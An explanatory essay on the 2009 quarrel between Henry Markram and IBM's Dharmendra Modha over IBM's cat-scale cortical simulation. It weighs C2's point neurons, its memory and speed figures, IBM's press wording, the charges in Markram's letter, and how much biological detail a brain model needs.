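# The 2009 dispute between Henry Markram and IBM's Dharmendra Modha over simulating a cat's cortex

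## What did IBM simulate in 2009, and what did it say it had simulated?

In November 2009 a team led by Dharmendra Modha at IBM's Almaden laboratory in California announced a computer simulation with more neurons and synapses than a cat's cerebral cortex. Days later Henry Markram, head of the Blue Brain Project in Lausanne, called the claim a hoax in a letter to IBM that he also sent to reporters.

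### Neurons, real and simulated

A neuron is a nerve cell that receives signals from other neurons and sends its own. Incoming signals raise or lower the small voltage across its outer membrane. When the voltage crosses a threshold, the neuron fires a spike, a brief electrical pulse that travels along a thin fibre called the axon. At the end of the axon, the spike reaches a synapse, the junction through which it affects the next neuron. Excitatory synapses make that neuron more likely to fire, and inhibitory synapses make it less likely to. Synapses also differ in strength, and most neuroscientists think that learning and memory depend on changes in that strength.

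The cerebral cortex is a six-layered sheet of this tissue, a few millimetres thick, at the surface of a mammal's brain. Researchers generally think it is responsible for higher cognition. The thalamus, deeper in the brain, relays much of the cortex's input. The IBM team estimated that a cat's cortex has somewhat under a billion neurons and a little over six trillion synapses. A simulation with about that many of each is called "cat-scale", whether or not it behaves like a cat's cortex.

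Programs that simulate neurons all leave out most of the cell, but some leave out more than others. A point neuron has no shape. It represents the whole cell with a few numbers, which simple rules update at each time step. A multi-compartment neuron keeps the cell's branching shape by dividing the branches into many connected segments, each with its own voltage and ion channels, the pores that let charged particles in and out. A signal that arrives far out on a branch can then fade, or combine with others, before it reaches the cell body. A multi-compartment neuron takes far more memory and computing than a point neuron.

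Helias, Kunkel and colleagues (2012), in *Supercomputers Ready for Use as Discovery Machines for Neuroscience*, say that the number of compartments a model neuron needs depends on the research question. Researchers who suspect that events inside the cell are decisive need many. Those who study the dynamics of large networks usually make do with one or a few, which saves memory and makes it easier to divide the work among processors. Much of the quarrel arose because Modha's team used point (single-compartment) neurons while Markram's project used multi-compartment ones.

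### The chip behind the simulations

IBM's aim was to develop a computer chip. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, funded the work through a programme named SyNAPSE (Systems of Neuromorphic Adaptive Plastic Scalable Electronics). "Neuromorphic" hardware imitates the organisation of nervous tissue. In its programme summary, DARPA gave the aim as "low-power electronic neuromorphic computers that scale to biological levels". It explained that power consumption limits how much data a conventional computer can process, while a brain handles a great deal on very little power. The supercomputer that IBM used in 2009 drew 1.4 megawatts, according to the blog Moral Machines (2009), whereas a brain uses less power than a light bulb.

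In *SyNAPSE*, posted in April 2008, Modha noted DARPA's recent call for proposals and named Todd Hylton as the programme's leader. By November, IBM and five universities had $4.9 million for a nine-month first phase. IBM said in *IBM Seeks to Build the Computer of the Future* (2008) that the initial research would demonstrate tiny, low-power devices that behave like synapses and work out the brain's functional microcircuits. Supercomputer simulation was one of several other strands. A year later, DARPA added $16.1 million for a second phase, which was to lead to a prototype chip.

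The planned chip would hold a million neurons and ten billion synapses. IBM meant to join 100 of these chips in the last phase, for 100 million neurons and a trillion synapses, according to ISPR's *IBM Unveils a new brain simulator* (2010), a reposted magazine report. Modha equated the cat-scale simulation with 1,000 chips, so it was about ten times the size of the hardware IBM intended to build.

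IBM's goal was hardware, and Modha (2009) explained how simulation would help in *Archives for 2009*, the web page that accompanied the announcement. Engineers could replace the default biological neurons and synapses in the simulator, C2, with models of the circuits they were considering for the chip, and see how a large network of them behaved before anyone made the chip. Modha also hoped that the simulations would help to show how the brain produces cognition, since neuroscience had no recipe for wiring up a thinking system.

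C2 updates the state of every neuron at each tick, for example once per simulated millisecond. When a neuron fires, C2 sends messages to the synapses concerned, and it updates only the synapses that receive one. The other synapses take up memory but need no computation. Helias and colleagues, who work on the rival simulator NEST, describe NEST's scheme as similar, so the method was a recognised one. They also complain that IBM had not made C2 or its source code available, and that its published descriptions omitted details needed to reproduce it.

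The team had been enlarging its models for three years. *Towards real-time, mouse-scale cortical simulations* (Modha, 2007) reported a first run with as many neurons as one hemisphere of a mouse's cortex. The team later labelled this run 40% of mouse scale. The table compares the three main earlier runs with the two from the 2009 paper. Slowdown is computing time divided by the biological time simulated.

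| Run | Processors | Memory | Neurons | Synapses | Time step | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% of mouse scale, December 2006 | 4,096 | 1 TB | 8 million | 50 billion | 1 ms | about 10 |
| Rat scale, April 2007 | 32,768 | 8 TB | 56 million | 448 billion | 1 ms | about 10 |
| 1% of human scale, March 2009 | 32,768 | 32 TB | 200 million | 2 trillion | 0.1 ms | 100 to 1,000 |
| Cat scale, measured wiring, 2009 | 147,456 | 144 TB | 1.617 billion | 8.87 trillion | 0.1 ms | about 643 per hertz |
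| Cat scale, random wiring, 2009 | 147,456 | 144 TB | 0.9 billion | 9 trillion | 1 ms | about 83 per hertz |

### Two runs on Dawn

Rajagopal Ananthanarayanan, Steven Esser and Modha of IBM, with Horst Simon of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, presented the work at a supercomputing conference in Portland, Oregon. Their paper, *The Cat is Out of the Bag*, won a Gordon Bell Prize, an award for achievement in high-performance computing. They ran the simulation on Dawn, a Blue Gene/P supercomputer that IBM had built for Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory.

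The paper reports two large runs, though public accounts usually describe a single cat-scale simulation. For the run with more neurons, the team based the wiring on measurements of which cell types in which layers of cat visual cortex connect to which others, and how often. It advanced this model in steps of 0.1 milliseconds. The other run used random wiring and one-millisecond steps, and was nearly eight times faster.

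The slowdown is given "per hertz", where hertz means the number of times the average neuron fires per second. C2 does its synaptic work only when spikes arrive, so a busy network takes longer to simulate than a quiet one of the same size. The team therefore divided the slowdown by the firing rate. At an average of one spike per neuron per second, simulating one second of the measured-wiring model took about 643 seconds, or nearly eleven minutes. At two spikes per second it would take roughly twice that. The randomly wired model took about 83 seconds at the one-spike rate.

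The rule is only approximate, because C2 updates every neuron at every time step, whether or not it fires, so shorter steps require more updates. With 1.617 billion neurons and 10,000 steps to the second, C2 made about 16 trillion neuron updates per simulated second. At a firing rate of one hertz, it also made some 18 trillion synaptic updates, counting two for each synapse (one when the sending cell fires and one when the receiving cell does), as Modha did for the rat-scale run in *FAQs and Summary* (2007). The randomly wired model required less than one trillion neuron updates per simulated second, so the finer time step accounts for at least part of the difference in speed between the two models.

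Memory set the size of both models. Modha had explained the constraint in 2007: for a simulation to run at a useful speed, the state of every neuron and synapse must fit in the computer's working memory, and synapses outnumber neurons by thousands to one, so the number of synapses that will fit is roughly the memory divided by the bytes each one needs. C2 had got that down to about 16 bytes. For the measured-wiring run the sum is

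8.87 trillion synapses × 16 bytes ≈ 142 trillion bytes, or 142 TB,

on a machine with 144 TB. (Computer engineers' terabytes are about a tenth larger than a trillion bytes, so there was a little more room than this suggests, and the neurons and the program itself had to go somewhere.) The earlier runs follow the same pattern. If one divides memory by synapses for each row of the table, the answer is always between 16 and 20 bytes. C2's networks grew from mouse to rat to cat as the computers did, and Michel McCoy, who directed Livermore's computing programme, remarked that the runs had used all of Dawn's nodes and all of its memory, which helped the laboratory to shake out a newly installed machine.

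Modha's web page gives 8.61 trillion synapses for the run with 1.62 billion neurons, while the paper gives 8.87 trillion. Only the paper's figure is consistent with the minimum number of synapses per neuron that the same page lists for any of the models, which is 5,485, since 1.617 billion times 5,485 is 8.87 trillion.

### What was in the model, and what it did

C2's neurons were simple, but they added up their inputs, fired, and fired less readily after sustained activity. Currents at the synapses rose and fell over time like those of four types of channel found in real cortex. Spikes took time to travel along axons. The synapses could learn by spike-timing-dependent plasticity (STDP), a rule that strengthens or weakens a synapse according to which of its two neurons fired first. The model had a thalamus as well as a cortex, so the team could feed in a stimulus by roughly the route a signal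 from the eye would take.

The 2009 model lacked major features of a real cat's cortex, including distinct areas for vision, hearing, movement and other functions, and the long bundles of fibres that join them. Modha described both as work in progress. The model was closer to a very large expanse of one kind of tissue, with wiring statistics from visual cortex in the better-founded run and random connections in the other. It had no eyes, ears or muscles, and Modha said he next planned to connect a model to senses and a body in a virtual world.

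On the same day, IBM also announced BlueMatter, a program developed with Stanford University that estimates the long-range wiring of the living human brain from magnetic resonance scans. In the longer text that PhysOrg ran as *Computer Based on Insights From The Brain Moves Closer to Reality* (2009), IBM presented the two together and described what scientists could do with the algorithm "when combined with the cortical simulator". Announcing both on the same day made it easy to credit the model with more anatomy than it had. The cat-scale runs did not contain a map of anyone's brain, and Modha's page shows that the team was still incorporating BlueMatter's data into its simulations.

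When the team gave the model a stimulus, activity passed from the thalamus to layers four and six of the cortex, then to layers two, three and five, and spread sideways within each layer. The delays before different populations of neurons responded matched those that physiologists have measured in animals. Without a stimulus, the network alternated between active and quiet periods, as cortex does in sleep or quiet waking, and showed rhythms in two frequency bands familiar from brain recordings, at 8 to 12 hertz and above 30 hertz. Modha called the spread of activity "remarkably similar" to that in experiments with real brains.

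These results are real but modest. The team had built measured connections between the layers into the model, so part of the order in which the layers became active was bound to come out right. The timing and the rhythms are better evidence, because nobody sets them directly. Still, a network can oscillate like sleeping cortex without being able to do anything a cat does, and the team reported no task that the model performed. The showpiece was a film that showed the shape of the IBM logo, which was the stimulus, spreading through the layers. Modha warned that the network "is NOT learning the IBM logo".

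### "Near real-time", "of the brain"

In its press release of 18 November, IBM (2009) announced "the first near real-time cortical simulation of the brain". It said the simulation "exceeds the scale of a cat cortex" and has "1 billion spiking neurons and 10 trillion individual learning synapses". The release gave no figure for the simulation's speed. It linked to Modha's blog for technical detail.

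Berkeley Lab published its version the next day, when the prize was announced. In *First Full-Scale Simulation of Cat-Size Cortex is a Gordon Bell Prize Winner*, Vu (2009) described a "near real-time cortical simulation of a brain" with the same numbers of neurons and synapses. The small change from "the brain" to "a brain" suggests a simulation of a particular brain rather than of something brain-like, but no such brain existed. Vu didn't say how much slower than real time the cat-scale runs were either.

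Modha, however, wrote near the top of his own page, posted on the day of IBM's press release, that the simulation "ran 100 to 1,000 times slower than real-time." The phrase "near real-time" on that page describes a human-scale simulation that might become possible in 2019. Modha wrote that C2's speed would increase "to approach real-time" as supercomputers improved. His account is hard to reconcile with IBM's description of the simulation in its release.

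In 2007 Modha had already called the rat-scale run "near real-time" when it took nine seconds of computing per simulated second, per hertz. That was a stretch, but a defensible one for a program with hundreds of billions of synapses, and Modha meant that a researcher could use it almost interactively. IBM used the phrase again in 2008 for a simulation "at a scale of a small mammal brain". It still used the phrase in 2009, when the networks were far larger and the slowdown was 9 to 70 times worse, depending on the run.

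A summary chart on Modha's page combines features of two different runs. Its totals of "1 billion" neurons and "10 trillion" synapses are a fair rounding-up of 0.9 billion and 9 trillion, the figures for the run with random wiring. But the chart lists them beside the 0.1 millisecond time step and "biologically realistic thalamocortical connectivity", which both belong to the other run. A reader would picture a single simulation with the best features of each. Both runs were cat-scale and the sizes are not exaggerated by much, so I would call this compression rather than invention, but every simplification makes the work look more impressive.

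Modha had been blunt about the limits of IBM's models since 2007. On his page that year, he answered the question "Is it a Rat Brain?" with "No". He added that any simulation is an approximation, "a kind of 'cartoon'", that biophysical realism was not his team's focus, and that the rat-scale model did not sniff cheese. In 2009 he wrote that the rat-scale simulation still did not sniff cheese and that the cat-scale one "does not chase the rat". Readers who got as far as Modha's page learned that IBM had matched a cat's cortex only in size.

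Many people missed Modha's disclaimer. The trade magazine CRN titled its story *IBM Simulates A Cat's Brain* and said that the scientists had simulated "a cat brain", words that IBM had avoided in its release. A commentator for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies quoted the same release in *IBM Moves Closer to Creating Computer Based on Insights from the Brain* and correctly distinguished a cat's brain from a structure with the scale and connection complexity of one. The commentator went slightly too far in denying that the model had any of a cat's actual connections, since one run took its wiring statistics from cats, though it copied no individual animal. In November 2011, two years after the disclaimer, Scientific American's *IBM Simulates 4.5 percent of the Human Brain* still credited the company, in the rest of its title, with "All of the Cat Brain".

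## What did Markram's letter allege, and which of its charges hold up?

### From partner to critic

Henry Markram made his name with experiments on synapses before he took up simulation. He varied the interval between the firing of two connected neurons and measured how the synapse between them changed. STDP, the learning rule in IBM's C2 simulator, summarises results like these. Markram wrote in his letter that he had discovered this rule. In a book excerpt, Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations*, the neuroscientist Sebastian Seung more cautiously called him one of the first to study the effect systematically. By 2009 Markram directed the Brain Mind Institute at EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne, which had founded the Blue Brain Project.

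IBM had been Markram's partner. In 2005 it signed an agreement with EPFL to simulate the brain on Blue Gene/L, then the world's fastest supercomputer. IBM wanted to showcase the machine, and the Blue Brain Project's name plays on the company's nickname, Big Blue. In *The Blue Brain Project*, Markram (2006) credited Blue Gene with "a quantum leap" in the detail at which researchers could model the brain. The same year he lectured at Almaden, Modha's laboratory, during *IBM Research's 2006 Almaden Institute Conference on Cognitive Computing*.

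According to Seung, Markram's relationship with IBM soured when Modha started a competing project there. In April 2007 the news site KurzweilAI reported IBM's first mouse-scale run under the headline *Mouse cortex simulated on supercomputer* (2007). Markram later said that he cut off all neuroscience collaboration with the company because of that claim. But he was still publishing with IBM's engineers in 2009, the year of the letter. *Neuronal spike exchange on a Blue Green/P supercomputer* (Hines, Kumar and colleagues, 2009), a conference abstract, compared two ways of passing spikes between processors. Markram and IBM's Sameer Kumar were both co-authors, and they and their colleagues thanked two more IBM employees for "invaluable advice". This was computer engineering, so it doesn't contradict what Markram said about neuroscience.

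### The letter

Markram wrote to Bernard Meyerson, IBM's chief technology officer, on 23 November 2009, five days after IBM's press release. Burt (2009), in *Rival Scientist Calls IBM Cat Brain Simulation a Scam*, reported on the letter the next day. Markram had sent copies to many reporters, including Sally Adee, who put the letter on the blog of IEEE Spectrum, an engineering magazine. Other sites soon passed it on. A GitHub user, jbenet (2012), posted the full text.

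"Dear Bernie," it begins, and Markram at once reminds Meyerson of a promise to "string this guy up by the toes" the last time Modha made such a claim, about the mouse. Only Markram's word supports this. Six numbered points follow:

1. C2's neurons are points, "missing 99.999% of the brain". They have no branches, no detailed ion channels and trivial synapses, and using STDP in this way is a joke.
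2. Such simulations have existed for decades under the name of artificial neural networks. Blue Brain ran tens of millions of these points as a benchmark four years earlier, and anyone with a big enough computer could run a billion.
3. The software is no innovation, "just a hoax and a PR stunt". NEST, pNeuron, SPIKE, CSIM and other programs can do the same, and Blue Brain could do it "this very second".
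4. The model is light years from a cat's brain and not even close to an ant's in complexity. Modha's misleading of the public is highly unethical.
5. No qualified neuroscientist would agree that it is close to a cat's brain.
6. Modha does not know what "reverse engineering" means. Markram hints that Modha took the term, and the progression from mouse to human, from Blue Brain in order to ride on its publicity.

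Markram also called it shocking that IBM and DARPA supported the announcement, and "beyond belief" that such work should win the Gordon Bell Prize. He wrote that he would have expected an ethics committee to string Modha up by the toes instead.

The website Next Big Future published a longer statement in which Markram repeated the charge of a hoax and added two checkable claims. He pointed out that Eugene Izhikevich had simulated 100 billion neurons in 2005, about 60 times as many as IBM. He also said that IBM's claim had not been peer-reviewed.

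### Point neurons and artificial neural networks

Markram was right that C2's neurons had no branches, and Modha had said so too. The page that accompanied the announcement describes them as "single-compartment", which means that they have no branches, and "phenomenological", which means that their equations imitate a neuron's behaviour without modelling the machinery that produces it.

The label "artificial neural network" fits less well. Each unit in such a network usually adds up its weighted inputs and passes on a number, without simulating spikes or the time signals take to arrive. C2 simulated both. Seung, who was critical of both projects, ranked Modha's neurons below Blue Brain's in realism but above the units of a conventional network.

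C2 also did not use "the simplest possible equation you can imagine". Helias and colleagues tested NEST with a neuron that has only three state variables, and they note that the simplest models of this class need as few as two arithmetic operations per time step, not counting those that add up the inputs. Computational neuroscientists use such neurons routinely. If a model that uses them does not count as neuroscience, then neither does most of the work that researchers do with NEST, the first program on Markram's own list.

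### Could other simulators have done it?

The developers of NEST later compared it with C2 on nearly the same hardware. Helias and colleagues took 131,072 processor cores of a Blue Gene/P at Jülich in Germany, not far short of Dawn's 147,456, and made their network about as large as the memory allowed. They also give the largest runs of two other programs. (NEURON is the simulator that ran Blue Brain's detailed cells, and "pNeuron" is presumably its parallel version.)

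| Program | Published | Machine | Neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPLIT | 2008 | Blue Gene/L | 22 million |
| C2 | 2009 | Blue Gene/P, 147,456 cores | 1.6 billion |
| NEURON | 2011 | Blue Gene/P, 131,072 cores | 4 million |
| NEST | 2012 | Blue Gene/P, 131,072 cores | 20 million |

The NEST team was trying for the largest possible network, though the NEURON team may not have been. NEST's neurons had about twice as many synapses each as C2's, and NEST had half the memory. Even so, C2 held about 39 times as many synapses in total. It stored about 57 synapses per kilobyte, compared with NEST's 3.3.

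Helias and colleagues attribute the difference to NEST's generality. NEST lets users mix different kinds of synapse in one network, which requires more bookkeeping, and it stores numbers at double precision, while C2 presumably used single. The two ran at similar speeds, with NEST taking about 50% longer for the same number of synapses per processor and the same firing rate. Markram therefore had a point about the method, since C2 did much the same thing as NEST and a determined team could have written a slimmer version of NEST.

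But nobody could have done it "this very second". According to Kunkel, Potjans and colleagues (2012), in *Meeting the memory challenges of brain-scale network simulation*, developers had designed most simulators for networks of around 100,000 neurons on clusters of up to a few hundred machines. In the simulator NEST, every processor kept an entry for every neuron in the network, including those on other processors. This hardly matters on a small cluster, but on a Blue Gene, which has very many processors and little memory for each, the entries take up memory needed for the synapses.

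Kunkel and colleagues put these entries at 72 bytes per neuron on the computer they used for their measurements. For a cat-scale network of 1.6 billion neurons, the entries would take up more than 100 GB on each processor before NEST created any synapses. Dawn had 1 GB per processor. Blue Gene/P's shorter memory addresses would have reduced the total, but not nearly enough to fit.

The NEST team had to restructure the program. Work on adapting it to Japan's K computer began in 2009, the year of the letter. According to *From laptops to supercomputers*, a later abstract on the project, the December 2012 release could handle 100 million neurons on that machine. In 2013, NEST ran a network slightly larger than IBM's. That run used about a petabyte of memory, seven times what Dawn had, according to RIKEN (2013).

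Blue Brain's own published tests were also far smaller. In their 2009 abstract, Hines and colleagues used about 256,000 artificial cells, far fewer than a billion, with up to 10,000 connections each, though they were testing communication and did not need to set a size record. Even the "tens of millions" that Markram mentioned in the letter would be 16 to 160 times smaller than IBM's simulation.

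Ben Chandler, a doctoral student at Boston University, made the same objection within days of the letter. He told Adee, in IEEE Spectrum's *The Cat Brain Cliff Notes* (2009), that he doubted other simulators could handle 147,000 processors or 144 terabytes. He was impressed that the workload varied by only 0.3 percent between processors, which matters because C2's processors synchronise at every time step and must all wait for the slowest. Chandler's group worked for HP and HRL, IBM's competitors within SyNAPSE, and had no obvious reason to flatter Modha, though it shared an interest in the programme's reputation. Helias and colleagues, who complained that they couldn't get C2's code, nevertheless called its methods "important technical advances".

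### Izhikevich's 100 billion neurons

Markram's point about Izhikevich holds up better. The blog post *Simulation of Large-Scale Brain Models* preserves the description from Izhikevich's website. On 27 October 2005 he finished running a model with 100 billion neurons and almost a quadrillion synapses, roughly the size of a human brain. It showed alpha and gamma rhythms and groups of neurons that switched between active and quiet states, which is much of what IBM reported four years later.

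One simulated second took 50 days on 27 processors, which is 4.3 million times slower than real time. IBM's run with measured wiring was about 643 times slower than real time at one spike per neuron per second.

Izhikevich can't have kept the synapses in memory. At C2's 16 bytes each, a quadrillion of them would fill 16,000 TB, or nearly 600 TB for each of his processors. After one of his lectures, the student news site TCU 360 reported in *researcher imitates real brain activity* that the run had processed more than 10,000 TB of data. The program almost certainly recomputed the connections each time it needed them. This works for random wiring, because a random number generator started from the same seed always gives the same sequence. It does not work for synapses that learn, because the computer has to store how each one has changed, but this version had no plasticity, according to the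 Neurosciences Institute's account of the run, copied on a page titled *large brain simulations*.

The two runs used similar amounts of processor time. Izhikevich's 27 processors worked for 1,350 processor-days. IBM's 147,456 processors needed about 1,100 processor-days per simulated second at the one-spike rate, and simulated less than a hundredth as many synapses. The comparison is rough because each of Izhikevich's processors was faster and had no learning to compute, and his network may have fired at a different rate. Still, it suggests that C2's advantage was that it could hold trillions of modifiable synapses and simulate a second in minutes.

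The IBM team opened itself to this criticism. The abstract of *The cat is out of the bag* (Ananthanarayanan, Esser and colleagues, 2009) described the simulations as "at unprecedented scale", but they were not unprecedented in their number of neurons. Izhikevich played down his own record, writing that it "sounds like a great achievement" but that he had always been more interested in the smallest and simplest brain that shows intelligence.

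### Peer review and the prize

If Markram meant that nobody had reviewed the paper, he was wrong. Leading computer science conferences publish full, peer-reviewed papers, and the IBM paper runs to twelve pages in the Portland conference's proceedings. A committee led by the computer architect Mateo Valero also judged it for the prize. If Markram meant that neuroscientists had not vetted the claim about a cat's cortex, he was probably right, since a supercomputing conference is not set up to do that.

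The same distinction applies to his attack on the award. The Gordon Bell Prize is a computing award, as Adee pointed out to readers who wanted the committee to take it back. Adee noted that it also covers "special achievements in scalability". Vu reported that IBM's team had won in the special category, for innovative techniques that bring new levels of performance to a real application. Modha explained that the committee may give such an award at its discretion, for reasons such as innovative techniques or non-traditional kinds of computation.

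The award is easy to defend by that standard. When Markram complained that having a big computer was "the only step", he overlooked how hard it is to use one. The NEST team had to rebuild its software before it could use the same type of machine.

But the prize lent authority to a claim the committee had not examined. Berkeley Lab put the prize and a "Cat-Size Cortex" in the same headline. A later Scientific American article said Modha had announced the simulation of a cat brain and won the prize "for this work". A reader could reasonably conclude that experts had certified a simulated cat brain.

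### Was the public deceived?

IBM did run the simulations, so Markram's claim of a hoax has to rest on what people said about them.

The paper itself holds up fairly well, apart from the phrase "unprecedented scale". Its subtitle refers only to "cortical simulations" with a given number of neurons and synapses. Greg Fish, who wrote about the quarrel in *ok, so maybe it's not exactly the cat's meow…* on his blog, Weird Things, read the paper and found enough detail to tell what the team had simulated. He noted that the team acknowledged that the model lacked the intricate details of a cortex and relied on best estimates for its connections. Fish sided with Markram on the science. He did not blame Modha for what bloggers had made of the news, but he thought the team's own talk of progress towards a machine with the brain's abilities was a "pretty daring" exaggeration. He compared it to tying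 many mopeds together, adding up their speeds and claiming to have the precursor of a supercar.

The press releases deserve more of the blame, mainly for the phrase "near real-time". Oddly, Markram never mentioned speed in the letter. He attacked "cat-scale" instead, which was a weaker charge. IBM used "scale" to mean the number of neurons and synapses, and the model was cat-scale by that measure. Markram took the word to imply a cat's complexity, as many readers surely did.

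Much of the damage came from the headlines and articles about IBM's announcement. CRN said that IBM had "replicated the cerebral cortex of your average house cat". Burt, in the article that reported Markram's protest, wrote that IBM had simulated "a brain similar to that of a cat". Adee's original post for IEEE Spectrum, quoted in Improbable Research's *Build-a-brain brouhaha*, said that IBM had announced it had "simulated a brain" with as many neurons and synapses as a cat's. In her follow-up, she wrote that every journalist who interviewed Modha had heard him object that it was not a cat brain but "a cat-SCALE simulation". She is unlikely to have checked with all of them, but the objection is consistent with what Modha had been writing since 2007.

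The remaining charges are the comparison with an ant's brain and the accusation of riding on Blue Brain. An ant's brain has a few hundred thousand neurons, so C2's network was thousands of times larger. If complexity means what a brain can do, Markram was right, but the comparison counted equally against his own project. Chandler told Adee that, as far as he knew, nobody had yet built a synthetic nematode.

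The evidence that Modha borrowed from Markram is only suggestive. Modha wrote in 2009 that cognitive computing seeks to engineer the mind "by reverse engineering the brain", and Markram had lectured at Modha's laboratory three years earlier. People certainly confused the two projects, but not always to Modha's benefit. In a comment on The Brains Blog's *deep blue simulates half a mouse brain*, a neuroscientist credited IBM's mouse-scale simulation to "these Blue Brain folks".

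### The coverage, and IBM's response

The letter spread quickly, partly because it was so rude. Popular Science summarised it in *Rat Brain Modelers Denounce IBM's Cat Brain Simulation as "Shameful and Unethical" Hoax* and concluded that Markram had a point. Gizmodo condensed it to a few lines in *Rat Brain Simulator Calls IBM's Cat Brain Simulation Bogus*. Neither tested his claim that anyone could repeat IBM's simulation.

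Some reporters asked about Markram's motives. A news story that circulated by email as *Darpa's Simulated Cat Brain Project a 'Scam'* repeated Adee's observation that he had a stake in the dispute, since he ran a rival project that also had ties to IBM. He was competing with Modha for attention, and earlier that year he had promised a simulated human brain within a decade. None of this makes his technical points wrong, but it may help explain why he called the work a hoax when "misleading" would have been enough.

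Massimiliano Versace, a Boston University researcher who worked with Chandler on SyNAPSE, told Adee that the conflict came from the need for two "species", a computer scientist to do the simulating and a neuroscientist to supply the brain. He thought Modha was as brilliant in computer science as Markram was in neuroscience. But Adee (2010) wrote in the summary of *Cat-brain fever*, a magazine piece that winter, that the motives behind brain simulations "are not always clear, even to the main characters".

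Neither IBM nor Modha seems to have answered the letter in public. Burt quoted no response from the company. Modha's last blog entry of 2009, announcing the prize, is dated 19 November, four days before Markram wrote. The following July, Modha (2010) reported in *IBM's Pat Goldberg Memorial Best Paper Award* that the company had given the cat paper one of its own research prizes. IBM later chose its words more carefully. When it announced a much larger run in 2012, it stressed that it had not built a realistic simulation of a complete brain, according to Popular Science's *Simulated Brain Ramps Up To Include 100 Trillion Synapses* (2012).

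## How much biological detail must a model have to count as simulating a brain?

IBM's model had as many neurons and synapses as a cat's cortex, but Markram thought this was almost irrelevant as long as the neurons were so crude. Besides size, a model can share a brain's structure and dynamics, with cells, wiring and patterns of activity like those neuroscientists record. It can also do what the brain does, such as recognise things, learn or steer a body.

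Success at one of these doesn't guarantee success at the others. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only about 300 neurons, and biologists have its connectome, a full map of the connections between them. Yet nobody had come close to simulating its whole nervous system when Sebastian Seung discussed the worm in a book excerpt in Scientific American. Most of its neurons do not spike, their electrical properties are hard to measure, and the connectome did not show which synapses excite and which inhibit.

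### From two variables to thousands

Eugene Izhikevich, whose 100-billion-neuron run Markram held up against IBM's, published one of the best-known point neurons in 2003. It belongs to the same phenomenological family as C2's neurons and has two variables, v and u:

dv/dt = 0.04v² + 5v + 140 − u + I

du/dt = a(bv − u)

Here v is the voltage across the neuron's membrane in millivolts, t is time in milliseconds, and I is the current arriving from synapses. The recovery variable u represents the ion channels that bring the voltage back down after the neuron has been active. The constant a sets how fast u changes, and b sets how strongly u responds to the voltage. When v reaches 30, the neuron has fired. The program then resets v to a lower value, c, and adds d to u, which makes the next spike harder to trigger.

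For the most common type of excitatory cell in the cortex, Izhikevich used a = 0.02, b = 0.2, c = −65 and d = 8. Without input, this cell rests at v = −70 and u = −14. If u stays at −14, the right-hand side of the first equation is negative when the voltage is between −70 and −55, so a small rise in voltage from rest fades. Above −55, that side is positive, and the squared term makes the voltage rise faster and faster until the neuron fires. Other values of the four constants produce cells that fire in bursts, or fire rapidly without slowing down.

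A multi-compartment neuron needs equations for each segment of its branches. Seung wrote that Blue Brain modelled each type of neuron with hundreds of compartments. Suppose a cell has 300. In Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley's classic 1952 description of a spiking membrane, each compartment needs four variables, one for its voltage, two for its sodium channels and one for its potassium channels. The cell therefore needs 300 × 4 = 1,200 variables, compared with two in Izhikevich's model. Blue Brain's cells also have more kinds of channel, and thousands of synapses with their own changing states. Because current flows between neighbouring compartments, the computer has to solve the equations for the whole tree together at every time step.

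Cremonesi and Schürmann, two members of the Blue Brain Project, later worked out how much computation the extra detail requires. Their 2020 paper, *Understanding Computational Costs of Cellular-Level Brain Tissue Simulations Through Analytical Performance Models*, counts the arithmetic needed to simulate one neuron for one second in three published models and predicts how fast each would run on a modern processor.

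| Model neuron | Operations per simulated second | Memory | Seconds simulated per second of computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point neuron, simple synapses | 230,000 | 270 KB | 3,400 |
| Point neuron, realistic synapses | 17 million | 10 KB | 170 |
| Multi-compartment neuron, realistic synapses | 8.5 billion | 2,900 KB | 0.34 |

The detailed neuron takes about 37,000 times as many operations as the simplest one. Not all of that comes from its branches, since the more realistic synapses alone raise the cost 74-fold. (The middle model needs the least memory because it lumps synapses together.)

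In 2009, nobody could have simulated as many neurons as Modha did in the detail Markram used. At 2.9 MB per cell, the 1.617 billion neurons in IBM's larger run would have needed about 4,700 TB, more than 30 times the memory of the Dawn supercomputer. Dawn could have held perhaps 50 million such cells, fewer than IBM's rat-scale model had.

### What does the computing?

Markram argued that a neuron's branches and ion channels do part of the brain's computing, so a model without them leaves out some of what it is supposed to explain. He also had a medical reason for including them. Adee reported in IEEE Spectrum that he was using Blue Brain to look for the roots of Alzheimer's disease, autism and depression. Many drugs for the brain act on ion channels and receptors, and researchers can't test the effect of blocking a channel in a model that has no channels. This argument supports including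 channels in models used for medical research, but it doesn't show that a model needs them to simulate vision or memory.

Modha's team argued in 2011 that because neurons communicate by spikes, a simulation that reproduced every spike in a brain, in response to any stimulus, would reproduce the brain's computation, whatever happened inside its model cells. The team thought that too much detail wastes computing power and hides the principles, while too little leaves black boxes that may not correspond to anything in the brain. It admitted that nobody knew the right level of detail in advance and that researchers would have to try several to find it.

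The thought experiment is sound as far as it goes, but C2 had not come near to passing the test it sets. IBM had matched the delays and rhythms of whole populations of neurons rather than individual spikes. The team acknowledged the obvious objection that a model may need dendritic compartments, ion concentrations and the shapes of proteins to get the spikes right. Experiments would have to settle whether it does.

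James Olds, a neuroscientist at George Mason University, told Adee that the field had no theory to settle how much detail a model needs. Without a theory of cognition, researchers can't identify the basic unit a model must contain, so they can't build it. Markram had bet on the neuron, but Olds asked what would follow if the important unit were the ion channel, or the tiny spine on which a synapse sits.

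Seung thought Markram's charge against IBM could also be made against Blue Brain. He argued that anyone can solve a huge number of equations and say that the result is like a brain, and he asked how outsiders could know that Markram wasn't a scammer too. Blue Brain's neurons were realistic, but the project had no clear criterion of success. It also lacked a connectome and relied instead on Peters' rule, which says that axons and dendrites meet by accident and form a synapse at each meeting point with some fixed probability. Neuroscientists had already found violations of the rule.

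Seung thought a simulation needs both a connectome and a good model of each type of neuron. Because the human brain has far fewer types of neuron than neurons, he expected the connectome to hold most of the information. The reverse may be true in the worm, where nearly every neuron is its own type. His objection about wiring also applied to IBM, since C2 had no connectome either. He added that a brain grows and removes connections, while both projects only changed the strength of existing ones.

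Some evidence now supports Seung's emphasis on wiring. Adee wrote in 2009 that nobody could simulate even a fruit fly reacting to a drink of sugar water. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues used a model of simple point neurons, wired according to the fly's connectome, to predict which neurons respond to sugar and trigger feeding.

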